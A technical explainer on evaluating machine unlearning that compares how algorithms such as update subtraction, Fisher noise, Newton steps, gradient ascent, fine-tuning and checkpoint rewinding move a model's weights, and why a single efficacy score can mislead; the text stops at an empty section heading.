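# Why the evaluation of machine unlearning may need several metrics: how algorithms change a model's parameters and what each metric registers

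## What unlearning aims at and the models it is compared with

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Some algorithms add noise to the model's weights, some subtract updates made during training, and some train the model further. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to score such methods with a single number. The score changed as they expected for retraining and for a method meant to end near a retrained model, but it moved in the opposite direction for a method that drives the weights back towards their untrained values. They suggested that several metrics might be necessary. Their results raise the question of whether one number can fairly compare methods that move a model's weights to different places.

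Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. Deleting the stored records is not enough, because attackers can still infer the deleted data from a model trained on them, as Becker explained in the Lamarr Institute's *I forgot to remember to forget* (2021). Training a new model without the data would solve the problem, but *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) lists three obstacles: retraining repeats the whole learning process to remove a few examples, privacy rules may stop a company from keeping the old data indefinitely, and a system that learns from a live stream may no longer have the old data.

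### Initial, original and retrained models

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. If a network has a million weights, their values define one point in a million-dimensional space, and changing any weight moves the point. Training starts from random weights (the initial model). Each step measures the network's error on a small batch of examples with a loss function, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many thousands of these steps trace a path from the initial model to the original model, which is the one trained on all the data.

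A deletion request splits the training data $D$ into the forget set $D_f$, which must be removed, and the retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. Training from scratch on the retain set alone gives the retrained model. An unlearning algorithm instead starts from the original model and outputs the unlearned model.

Retraining without the forget set follows its own path, so the retrained model is generally not an earlier point on the original model's training path. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, constructed a case in which the two paths end in qualitatively different solutions. Their data contain an easy cue that predicts the label everywhere, and a harder cue that predicts it in the retain set but points to the wrong label in the forget set. They scaled the inputs so that the harder cue cancels out over the full data. Training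 on all the data then produces a network that relies on the easy cue and never learns the harder one. Training without the forget set, however small a fraction of the data it was, produces a network that relies on the harder cue, with the easy one becoming negligible. To match retraining in this case, an unlearning algorithm has to teach the network something new, which erasing alone cannot do. The exact cancellation makes the case artificial, so it proves that such differences can occur but gives little evidence of how often they do.

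"The retrained model" also refers to many possible models. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches, so each seed leads to somewhat different final weights. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) treat the result of training as a probability distribution over weights, written $P(w \mid D)$ for training on all the data and $P(w \mid D_r)$ for training on the retain set.

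The distance from an unlearned model to a single retrained model is therefore hard to interpret. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, give two reasons. Networks trained on identical data can end with dissimilar weights because their random seeds differed. And in many networks, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the position in weight space but not the function the network computes. Single runs are unreliable for output measures too. The evaluation framework *SUPREME* (2026) tests, over ten seeds, a method that trains an image classifier on random labels for the forget set. The classifier's forget-set accuracy was on average 49 percentage points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points. This spread is a good reason to distrust a comparison based on one seed, although it doesn't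 measure how much retrained models vary, because part of it came from the random choice of forget set and from chance inside the algorithm.

### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning means that unlearned models have the same distribution as retrained models. Retraining achieves this trivially. A method that takes less computation is to divide the data into shards, train a separate sub-model on each, and retrain only the sub-models whose shards contained deleted examples. The saving disappears once every shard is affected, and Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, changes to as few as 150 data points are enough for this to happen. Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model to resemble a retrained one, without requiring an exact match.

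How close is close enough? Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed a standard borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $M$ the removal mechanism and $x$ the example to remove. The mechanism performs ε-certified removal if, for every dataset $D$, every $x$ in it and every collection $T$ of possible models,

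$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus \{x\}) \in T\big)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

For any set of models, the probability that removal produces a model in the set, divided by the probability that retraining does, must be close to one. With ε = 0.1, this ratio must lie between about 0.90 and 1.11. With ε = 0, removal and retraining produce the same distribution of models.

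A looser version adds a small allowance δ. Written for a whole forget set and an unlearning algorithm $U$, it requires both

$$P\big(U(A(D), D_f) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon} P\big(A(D_r) \in T\big) + \delta$$

and

$$P\big(A(D_r) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon} P\big(U(A(D), D_f) \in T\big) + \delta.$$

Guo and colleagues interpret δ as an upper limit on the probability that the ε bound fails. Without δ, the ratio would be infinite if unlearning had any chance, however small, of producing a model from a set that retraining never reaches. Later authors call the relaxed condition (ε, δ)-unlearning.

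The definition compares distributions because closeness between two individual models is not enough. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which one weight is non-zero only if a particular example was in the training data. A removal method that shrinks this weight to a tiny non-zero value produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the example was there. Distance in weight space can therefore be small even when the deleted data are still detectable, and it can also be large between two networks that compute the same function.

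Guo and colleagues could prove certified removal for linear classifiers. Deep networks rarely allow such a proof, and a direct check would mean comparing distributions in a space with millions or billions of dimensions, as Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out. Researchers mostly test what the definition implies for a model's outputs. In a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe, the organisers compared 512 unlearned with 512 retrained models. For each forgotten example they looked for the rule that best told the two groups apart by their outputs, and turned its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) into an estimate of ε:

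$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

If δ is negligible and the best rule has false positive and false negative rates of 50%, the estimate is zero. If both rates are 10%, the estimate is log 9, or about 2.2, and the unlearned models are easy to identify.

### Efficacy, fidelity and efficiency

Closeness to a retrained model is one of several things that users of unlearning care about. Becker and Liebig use three terms from Warnecke and colleagues. *Efficacy* means that the unlearned model contains as little information as possible about the forget set. *Fidelity* means that it still performs well on the remaining data. *Efficiency* means that producing it takes less computation than retraining. Fidelity is easy to measure with accuracy, and efficiency with running time. *An Introduction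 to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) found little consensus on efficacy.

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for different goals. Becker and Liebig want the model to contain little information about the forget set, while Hayes and colleagues want it to be similar to the retrained model. An untrained network meets the first goal, since its random weights don't depend on any data, but it is clearly different from a retrained model. Golatkar and colleagues concede that setting all the weights to fixed constants would satisfy their formal definition of forgetting, which accepts a match with any procedure that never used the forget set. The (ε, δ) inequalities rule this out, because retraining would almost never produce those constants. Whether a method that moves a model toward its initial state has done well therefore depends on which goal the evaluator is using.

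Becker and Liebig argue for scoring efficacy and fidelity separately. Their example of the alternative is the objective that Golatkar and colleagues minimise, the Forgetting Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{loss on the retain set} + \lambda \cdot \text{divergence from a model that never saw the forget set}.$$

An algorithm can lower the sum just by improving on the retain set, without removing anything about the forget set, so a lower sum does not by itself show better forgetting.

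Later combined scores multiply instead of adding. The competition's final score was forgetting quality times the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's, on the retain set and again on the test set. The "tug-of-war" score in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) is

$$(1 - g_f)(1 - g_r)(1 - g_t),$$

where each $g$ is the absolute gap in accuracy between unlearned and retrained model, on the forget, retain and test sets. Multiplication has one advantage, in that good accuracy cannot compensate for a forgetting factor of zero. Otherwise the objection stands. Hold the forget-set gap at 0.20 and close the other two gaps from 0.10 to nothing, and the score rises from 0.65 to 0.80 with no change on the forget set.

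Separate scores also have a weakness, since a ruined model may score very well on efficacy. The competition entry with the best forgetting quality pruned 99% of the network's weights, and its score fell more than any other entry's once accuracy was included. Reports should therefore list the two scores separately, and readers need to look at both.

### Membership inference

The usual test of efficacy is a membership inference attack, in which someone with access to a model tries to tell whether a given example was in its training data. The attack works because models tend to be more confident and have lower loss on examples they trained on. In the classic version, the attacker trains "shadow" models on data they choose, observes how outputs differ between examples those models did and did not train on, and fits a classifier to the difference.

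Hayes and colleagues describe the adaptation to unlearning as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set, and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a forgotten example or one the model never saw. The attacker must guess which it is. If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no attacker can do better than chance, which is why *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats attack results near 50% as success.

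An attack can fail because it is weak, so Becker and Liebig call a failed attack a necessary but not a sufficient sign of forgetting. Most unlearning papers had used one attacker for all examples. When Hayes and colleagues fitted a separate attacker to each example, unlearning methods that had looked private turned out to leak information, and some had made examples in the retain set easier to identify than before. Georgiev and colleagues add that a classifier answering at random passes even a strong test of this kind, because it treats forgotten and unseen examples alike.

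### Why a retrained model may still get forgotten examples right

A network that never trained on one photograph of a cat will probably still recognise the cat, because it learned about cats from other photographs, so simply checking whether a model gets the forget set wrong is not a reliable test of unlearning. Becker and Liebig removed varying shares of one class of handwritten digits and retrained models without them. The retrained models got none of the removed images right when the whole class was gone, 57% when 80% was gone, 89% when half was gone, 96% when a quarter was gone, and all of them when a tenth was gone. In the NeurIPS competition, where the task was to predict age from a face, retrained models were right on 85.6% of the forget set.

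Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, put the principle this way: unlearning in the sense of the (ε, δ) definition removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. (Removing a whole concept, such as dangerous know-how, is a different goal.) For a single example, a memorization score due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman captures what there is to remove:

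$$\text{mem}(x) = P(\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained on } D) - P(\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained on } D \setminus \{x\}).$$

A typical cat image scores near zero, so deleting it should barely change the model. A cat image labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would give that answer without having trained on that image.

An algorithm can therefore forget too much as well as too little. Many methods raise the loss on forgotten examples, but Georgiev and colleagues point out that it should rise only to a retrained model's loss on the same example. That level varies between examples and is unknown without retraining. Matching the retrained model's average accuracy is also not enough. Triantafillou and colleagues found in the competition that methods with similar accuracy gaps could differ widely in their estimated ε. The tug-of-war score has the same limitation. On Becker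 and Liebig's average accuracies for forgetting a quarter of the class, the original model would score 0.96 out of 1 without any unlearning.

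## How different unlearning algorithms move the weights

An unlearning algorithm's update rule, the formula that turns the original weights into the unlearned ones, shows more about how the weights changed than accuracy does, which shows little. Mercuri and colleagues sort approximate methods by whether their formulas use the forget set, the retain set, or information saved during the original training.

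A toy model with a single weight $w$ can show most of the differences. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 9 and 4, the loss on a number $x$ is $(w-x)^2$, and training starts from $w = 0$. The total loss is lowest at the average of the data, so training to convergence gives an original model with $w = 5$. If the forget set is the number 9, retraining without it gives $w = 3$, the average of 2 and 4. An ideal unlearning algorithm would therefore move the weight from 5 to 3. In a real network with millions of weights, an algorithm can also end up off the line through the original and retrained models.

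### Amnesiac Unlearning: subtracting stored updates

A network's final weights are its initial weights $w_0$ plus every update that training made. If training runs for $E$ epochs (passes through the data) of $B$ batches each, and $\Delta_{e,b}$ is the update from batch $b$ of epoch $e$, then

$$w = w_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Delta_{e,b}.$$

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed subtracting the updates from every batch that contained a forgotten example:

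$$w_u = w - \sum_{(e,b)\,:\,\text{batch contains a forgotten example}}\Delta_{e,b}.$$

The model's owner has to record which examples were in which batch, and keep the update from any batch that might need undoing. Each update contains as many numbers as the model has weights. Becker and Liebig trained on handwritten digits for 50 epochs of 32 batches, so a complete record would take up 1,600 times as much space as the model.

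The share of training that a request undoes grows quickly with the size of the forget set. Becker and Liebig had 1,000 training images in batches of 32. If a request names $k$ images, a batch escapes only when all 32 of its images come from the other $1000-k$. The expected share of reverted batches is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{1000-k}{32}}{\binom{1000}{32}} = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{31}\frac{1000-k-j}{1000-j}.$$

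For one image the product reduces to 968/1000, so the method reverts 3.2% of the updates. For ten images the product is about 0.721, and the share is 27.9%. For 100 images, the whole class in this experiment, the product is about 0.032 and the share is 96.8%. A rough check gives nearly the same answer: if each image in a batch has a 90% chance of being one to keep, all 32 are safe with probability $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%. The intermediate requests in the experiment, for 25 and 50 images, revert about 56% and 81%. (These figures are for full batches. The last batch of each epoch has only eight images, which lowers the overall shares slightly.)

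So a request to forget a tenth of the data undoes almost all of the training, including most of what the network learned from the retain set. Graves and colleagues designed the method for much smaller removals. They found that accuracy stays close to its old level if the method reverts 1% of the batches or fewer, and drops quickly beyond that. Even Becker and Liebig's smallest request, a single image, reverted more than 1% of the batches. Graves and colleagues also recommend a little further training after larger removals. Becker and Liebig's formula does not include this step, and most of their networks ended up with accuracy close to guessing.

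Subtracting updates scattered through training does not return the network to an earlier point on its training path, because an earlier point is $w_0$ plus all the updates up to some moment. Each update also depends on the weights at the time, and therefore partly on earlier updates. Suppose the toy model trains on one number at a time, in the order 2, 9, 4, and each update moves the weight halfway to the current number. The weight goes from 0 to 1, then to 5, then to 4.5, so the updates are +1, +4 and −0.5. Subtracting the update from the 9 gives 0.5, a value the weight never had during training. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 2.5. The results differ because subtraction keeps the last update of −0.5, which was computed when the weight was 5. Without the 9, the weight would have been 1 at that step and the update would have been +1.5.

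Becker and Liebig describe the method as moving the model towards its initial state. Subtracting every update does give exactly $w_0$, and subtracting 97% of them leaves the model close to it. But a smaller removal can move the model away from $w_0$. If the toy model forgets the 4 instead of the 9, undoing the −0.5 update puts the weight at 5, which is farther from the start than the original model's 4.5. Becker and Liebig also note that forgetting examples one after another gives the same result as forgetting them all at once, so a long series of deletions without repair training leads back towards the untrained network.

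### The other method in the "Amnesiac" paper

Graves and colleagues proposed two methods with similar names. "Amnesiac Unlearning" is the subtraction method. The other, called simply "Unlearning", trains the network on wrong labels. To forget a class, it gives each example in the class a random incorrect label. To forget selected examples, it replaces each one with a few copies that have random incorrect labels. It then trains the network on the altered data for a few rounds. This method needs no stored updates, but the owner must keep the sensitive data until the procedure ends.

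Some later authors use "Amnesiac" for the relabelling method. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024), for example, describes Amnesiac as relabelling each forgotten example once. Results for "Amnesiac" in different papers may therefore come from different algorithms that share only their origin. Becker and Liebig tested the subtraction method.

Relabelling moves the weights to a different point than subtraction does. It trains the network to give wrong answers on the forget set, whereas a retrained network often gets such examples right. When Golatkar and colleagues tried a similar method, the network's uncertainty about the forgotten images clustered around the level of pure guessing, unlike a retrained network's. They point out that this can make the forgotten images easier for an attacker to notice than before unlearning.

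### Fisher Forgetting: adding noise

Fisher Forgetting, which Golatkar and colleagues introduced, adds random noise to the original weights:

$$w_u = w + (\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}\,F^{-1/4}\,n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix on the retain set, which measures how strongly the model's log-probabilities respond to small changes in each weight. In practice the method uses only the diagonal of $F$, which has one number per weight. The constant $\sigma_h^2$ is the assumed variance of the gap between original and retrained weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for forgetting. The owner needs the retain set to calculate $F$, but doesn't need a record of training.

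The power of minus one quarter comes from balancing two costs. For a single weight, noise with variance $s^2$ raises the retain loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}Fs^2$. The remaining divergence from a retrained model with the same noise is about $\sigma_h^2/(2s^2)$. The sum

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Fs^2 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_h^2}{2s^2}$$

is lowest when $s^4 = \lambda\sigma_h^2/F$, so the standard deviation $s$ is proportional to $F^{-1/4}$. If one weight's Fisher information is 10,000 times smaller than another's, it gets ten times as much noise. Weights that matter little for the retained data change the most. Golatkar and colleagues report that a power of minus one half worked better in their experiments, which would make the factor 100. Becker and Liebig followed the implementation rather than the published formula.

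The noise has an average of zero, so the unlearned models scatter around the original one. On average this increases the squared distance to the retrained weights $w_r$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_u - w_r\|^2 = \|w - w_r\|^2 + \text{total variance of the noise}.$$

The same holds for the distance to the initial model. The noise makes it harder for an observer to tell a noisy original model from an equally noisy retrained one. In the toy model, these are two bell curves centred on 5 and 3. They are easy to tell apart with a standard deviation of 0.1 and nearly coincide with a standard deviation of 10, but at 10 neither model predicts well. Becker and Liebig group Fisher Forgetting with retraining because of its aim, but the noise doesn't move the weights toward the retrained model.

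The method therefore relies on the original and retrained models already being close. Golatkar and colleagues checked this by following the straight line between two such networks, and found that the retain loss along it was almost flat. But they had started both networks from the same pre-trained weights, which made them less likely to end up far apart. When they removed 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the noise still raised the error on the retain set from zero to 8%. The error on the forget set was 23.3%, fairly close to the retrained model's 19.3%.

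In Becker and Liebig's runs, unlearning produced a model practically the same as the original. They attribute this to the implementation's clipping of the Fisher values.

### Newton and influence-function steps: estimating the retrained optimum

A Newton step tries to jump straight to the minimum of the retain loss $L_r$. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the Hessian $H_r$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes:

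$$w_u = w - H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L_r(w).$$

The step treats the loss as quadratic and moves to its minimum. In the toy model the loss is quadratic, so the step reaches the true minimum. At $w = 5$, the gradient of the loss on the numbers 2 and 4 is 8 and the second derivative is 4, so the step moves $w$ to $5 - 8/4 = 3$, which is exactly the value that retraining gives.

Guo and colleagues write the step in terms of the forgotten data. If training has converged, the gradients of the forget and retain losses cancel, so $-\nabla L_r(w)$ equals $\nabla L_f(w)$ and

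$$w_u = w + H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L_f(w).$$

The added term is also called the influence function of the forgotten data on the weights. An owner who has saved the Hessian of the full loss can calculate this term without the retain set. But the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which is a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights, so people must approximate it for large networks. The diagonal approximation that Golatkar and colleagues used for their noise was too crude for a Newton step, so Fisher Forgetting omits the step.

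For least-squares regression, Guo and colleagues prove that the step reaches the retrained solution. For other linear classifiers, it leaves a small residual gradient whose direction may leak information about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues hide this gradient by adding a random term to the loss during the original training, so the model's owner has to plan for deletion in advance. The size of the residual depends on the setting. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) found a non-zero residual on the NYU-Depth dataset even after long training. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that high-dimensional problems need at least two steps to guarantee good predictions, even when removing one data point.

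Early stopping is also a problem for the Newton step, which moves the weights toward the minimum, whereas a retrained model would have stopped short of it. For quadratic losses, Golatkar and colleagues derived a correction that computes the initial weights from the final ones, then computes where training on the retain set for the same length of time would have taken them. The correction proved critical in their test on a logistic regression model trained for only ten epochs.

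In neural networks, it is unclear which model an influence step approximates. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) derived the approximation for models at the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one with a single lowest point. It also reported useful results for a convolutional network, but the comparison models had been trained for 30,000 more steps from the original weights rather than retrained from scratch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that for neural networks the estimates are often a poor match for retraining without the data point, and a much better match for the proximal Bregman response function. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, this function changes the loss on the chosen data point while penalising distance from the current model, both in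 its weights and in its outputs. An influence step on a deep network is therefore meant to reach the retrained model, but more plausibly reaches a model close to the original that does worse on the forgotten example.

### Gradient ascent and descent-ascent

Training lowers the loss by moving against the gradient. Gradient ascent moves with it, on the forget set only:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla L_f(w_t),$$

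where $\eta$ is the step size. It needs the forget set and nothing else, which makes it popular for large language models. Although it looks like training in reverse, it uses gradients at the current weights, while the original training used gradients at weights the model has long since left.

Gradient ascent has no natural endpoint. The usual loss for classifiers and language models is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the toy model, ascent on the number 9 pushes the weight down from 5, past the retrained model at 3 and the initial model at 0, and continues for as long as it runs. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* that there is no set rule for the number of steps. Ascent on the toy model should stop when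 the loss on the 9 reaches 36, but finding that number requires the retrained model.

Descent-ascent adds a force in the other direction, by lowering the retain loss at the same time or in alternation:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_r(w_t) - \nabla L_f(w_t)\big).$$

Descent-ascent requires the retain set, or a sample of it, and has a different target from retraining. Each forgotten example has a weight of +1 in the total loss in the original training, 0 in retraining, and −1 in descent-ascent. With these weights the toy model settles at −3, moving eight units when two were enough. If $L_r$ and $L_f$ are averages over their sets, as in the objective that Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, each example in a small forget set counts for far more than a retained one, and the toy model never settles. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also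 prove that the solution can lie on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one.

The results depend heavily on the settings. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran both methods on image classifiers with many step sizes and durations, and most runs either stayed near the original model or broke it. A few runs did well at forgetting ten random images, but finding them required comparing the results with retrained models afterwards. On one harder forget set, some descent-ascent runs improved without ruining the classifier, but they used about a quarter as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* reports a run of gradient ascent on 1% of the training data that had little effect. The classifier still got every example it was meant to forget right, and a membership inference attack did about as well as on the original model.

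The effect of unlearning also depends on what is in the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues used a version that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on everything else, for ten epochs. When they removed a whole class, the error on it rose to 100%, as in a retrained model. When they removed 100 images from a class, the error on those images stayed at zero, while the retrained models' error was between 15% and 19% depending on the dataset. A plausible reason is that the remaining images of the class kept the model's predictions on the removed ones correct. Baluta and colleagues saw a related effect in a translation model with 220 million parameters. It could unlearn unusual text with almost no loss of translation quality, but unlearning ordinary sentences quickly made its translations worse.

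Two models that have trained on the same data can also end up far apart. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove this for linear regression models that learned the same datasets in a different order. If $\Delta w_0$ is the difference between their weights before ascent, then after $t$ steps it is

$$\Delta w_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_f^{\top}X_f\right)^{t}\Delta w_0,$$

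where $X_f$ contains the inputs of the $k$ forgotten examples. Any difference in the directions that those inputs span grows exponentially. In the toy model with a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the gap between two weights by 1.1, so weights that start 0.1 apart are almost 12 apart after 50 steps. Both cannot be close to the same retrained model.

Yu and colleagues found the same dependence on training history in language models. They fine-tuned copies of a model on four datasets in different orders, then used the same gradient ascent to unlearn one dataset, a set of refusals to unsafe requests. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 7.9 if the model had learned them first and by only 0.2 if last. The proof covers gradient ascent alone, so it doesn't rule out success for methods that also use the retain set.

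### Fine-tuning on the retain set

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training from the original weights but leaves out the forget set:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_r(w_t).$$

Fine-tuning needs the retain set but no record of the original training. It is meant to make the network gradually forget data it is no longer trained on. Graves and colleagues call their version "naive retraining", but its results start at the original model's accuracy, so in this report's terms it is fine-tuning.

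If the loss is convex with a single minimum, fine-tuning ends at the retrained model. The toy model descends from 5 to 3. A large network usually has many sets of weights with almost no retain loss, and the original model is already at one of them. The gradient there is close to zero, so fine-tuning moves the weights very little. After ten epochs of fine-tuning without one celebrity's photographs, a face classifier that Golatkar and colleagues tested still recognised the celebrity in all of those photographs, while a retrained classifier did so in none. Graves and colleagues found that after ten epochs their network was still about 40% accurate on the data they wanted to remove from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

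Larger steps can move the network away from its original weights, but it may not end up near the retrained model. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, a fine-tuned classifier was 94.7% accurate on the forget set, close to the retrained model's 94.2%. But its accuracy was 97.4% on the retain set, against 100% for the retrained model, and 90.9% on the test set, against 94.3%. Because accuracy declined generally, the match on the forget set is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model had approached the retrained one.

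### Rewinding to a checkpoint and training on

The sixth family goes back along the training path before it goes forward. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, train a model for $T$ steps and save a checkpoint $K$ steps before the end. When a deletion request arrives, they load the checkpoint, take $K$ steps on the retain set, and add noise:

$$w'_0 = w_{T-K}, \qquad w'_{t+1} = w'_t - \eta\,\nabla L_r(w'_t), \qquad w_u = w'_K + \text{noise}.$$

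Unlike Amnesiac Unlearning, rewinding removes consecutive updates from the end of training, so the checkpoint contains weights the model had earlier in training. Further training then replaces the removed updates.

In the toy model, rewinding further brings the result closer to retraining. Suppose the model trains on all three numbers at once for three steps, each covering half the remaining distance to 5. It goes from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375. Retraining from 0 for three steps towards 3 gives 2.625. Rewinding one step and then taking one step towards 3 gives 3.375, and rewinding two steps and then taking two towards 3 gives 2.875. Rewinding all three is the same as retraining. A partial rewind leaves some influence from the forget set because the checkpoint had already trained on it. The noise is meant to hide this influence.

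An owner who saved no checkpoint can reconstruct one. An ordinary training step is $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla L(w_t)$, so the earlier weights satisfy

$$w_t = w_{t+1} + \eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

The unknown $w_t$ is on both sides of the equation, so Mu and Klabjan solve for it with the proximal point method, an optimisation routine that works if the step size is small enough. Gradient ascent on the full dataset would use the slope at $w_{t+1}$ instead of the slope at $w_t$. In the toy model, a step towards 5 takes the weight from 3 to 4. Starting from 4, solving the equation recovers 3, while gradient ascent with the same step size ends at 3.5.

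Mu and Klabjan prove (ε, δ)-unlearning for this procedure, even for the irregular losses of neural networks, if the loss is smooth and its gradients are bounded. The noise the proof requires falls to zero at a full rewind, but most of the reduction comes near the full rewind. For a small forget set, the noise is proportional to $(1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K$, where $L$ is here the maximum rate at which the gradient can change. With 1,000 training steps and $\eta L = 0.01$, rewinding halfway reduces the required noise by less than 1%. The proof also assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, whereas the experiments used large batches.

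One of those experiments removed a few celebrities from the training data of a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Mu and Klabjan measured its performance with AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the forget set, the original model scored 0.999 and the retrained model 0.946. Fine-tuning, Fisher Forgetting and SCRUB (a method related to descent-ascent) all stayed above 0.997. Rewinding by 7–10% of training gave 0.924, and rewinding by 74% gave 0.900. Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop as better unlearning, but the longer rewind matched the retrained model less closely. The noise added to the rewound models probably explains part of the gap, since the retrained model had no added noise and also scored higher on the retain set.

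The table below gives the main rules in short form, with the relabelling method included because of its confusing name.

| Family | Rule | Intended target | Likely endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac Unlearning | Subtract all updates from batches with a forgotten example | A model without those updates | Near the original if very few batches are involved; near the initial model if almost all are |
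| Random relabelling | Train on wrong labels for the forget set | No usable knowledge of the forget set | A model that guesses or errs on the forget set more than a retrained one |
| Fisher Forgetting | Add noise scaled by $F^{-1/4}$ | A model that an observer can't tell from a noisy retrained one | A random point around the original |
| Newton and influence steps | $w - H_r^{-1}\nabla L_r(w)$ | The retrained optimum | The retrained model for quadratic losses; often a neighbour of the original in deep networks |
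| Gradient ascent | $w + \eta\nabla L_f(w)$, repeated | High loss on the forget set | None; stopping time decides between the original and a broken model |
| Descent-ascent | $w - \eta(\nabla L_r(w) - \nabla L_f(w))$, repeated | High forget loss with low retain loss | Varies with settings; may overshoot the retrained model or move away from it |
| Fine-tuning | $w - \eta\nabla L_r(w)$, repeated | The retrained model, through gradual forgetting | The retrained model for convex losses; often near the original in deep networks |
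| Rewinding | Return to $w_{T-K}$, train on the retain set, add noise | The retrained model | Closer to the retrained model with a longer rewind, apart from the noise |

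## The efficacy score and why it depends on where the model ends up

Becker and Liebig wanted a score that an evaluator could compute from only the unlearned model and the forget set. They based it on Fisher information, as Fisher Forgetting does, but computed that information on the forget set instead of the retain set.

### From Fisher information to one number

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $p_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$ on input $x$. The Fisher information matrix for a dataset $D$ is

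$$\mathcal{I}(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x \in D} -\frac{\partial^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^{\top}}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over labels $y$ that the model itself would predict. The second derivatives measure how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the weights move. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight. Becker and Liebig's classifier for handwritten digits has more than half a million weights, so its full matrix would have over 250 billion entries.

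Two simplifications make the calculation practical. A standard identity, which Kirsch and Gal (2022) set out in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, replaces the second derivatives with products of first derivatives. Each diagonal entry then becomes the expected square of the derivative with respect to one weight. Becker and Liebig keep only the diagonal. They also use each example's true label, instead of averaging over the labels the model might predict. Write $g_{n,i}$ for the derivative of the log-probability of example $n$'s true label with respect to weight $i$, and let the dataset have $N$ examples. The diagonal entry for weight $i$ is then approximately

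$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}^2.$$

Adding up the diagonal gives the trace,

$$i(\theta; D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i g_{n,i}^2,$$

which is the average squared length of the gradient over the examples. The efficacy score is its reciprocal on the forget set:

$$\text{efficacy}(\theta; D_f) = \frac{1}{i(\theta; D_f)},$$

or infinity if the trace is zero. A lower score is meant to be better.

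In the one-weight toy model, the loss on the number 9 is $(w-9)^2$, so the squared gradient is $4(w-9)^2$. This is 64 at the original model ($w=5$), 144 at the retrained model ($w=3$) and 324 at the initial model ($w=0$). The corresponding efficacy scores are about 0.016, 0.007 and 0.003. Retraining improves the score, but returning to the initial model improves it more. A model at $w=15$ would have the same score as the retrained model because it is just as far from 9 on the other side. The score depends on how steep the loss is where the model ends up, not on the direction it moved to get there.

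### A bound that needs only one gradient

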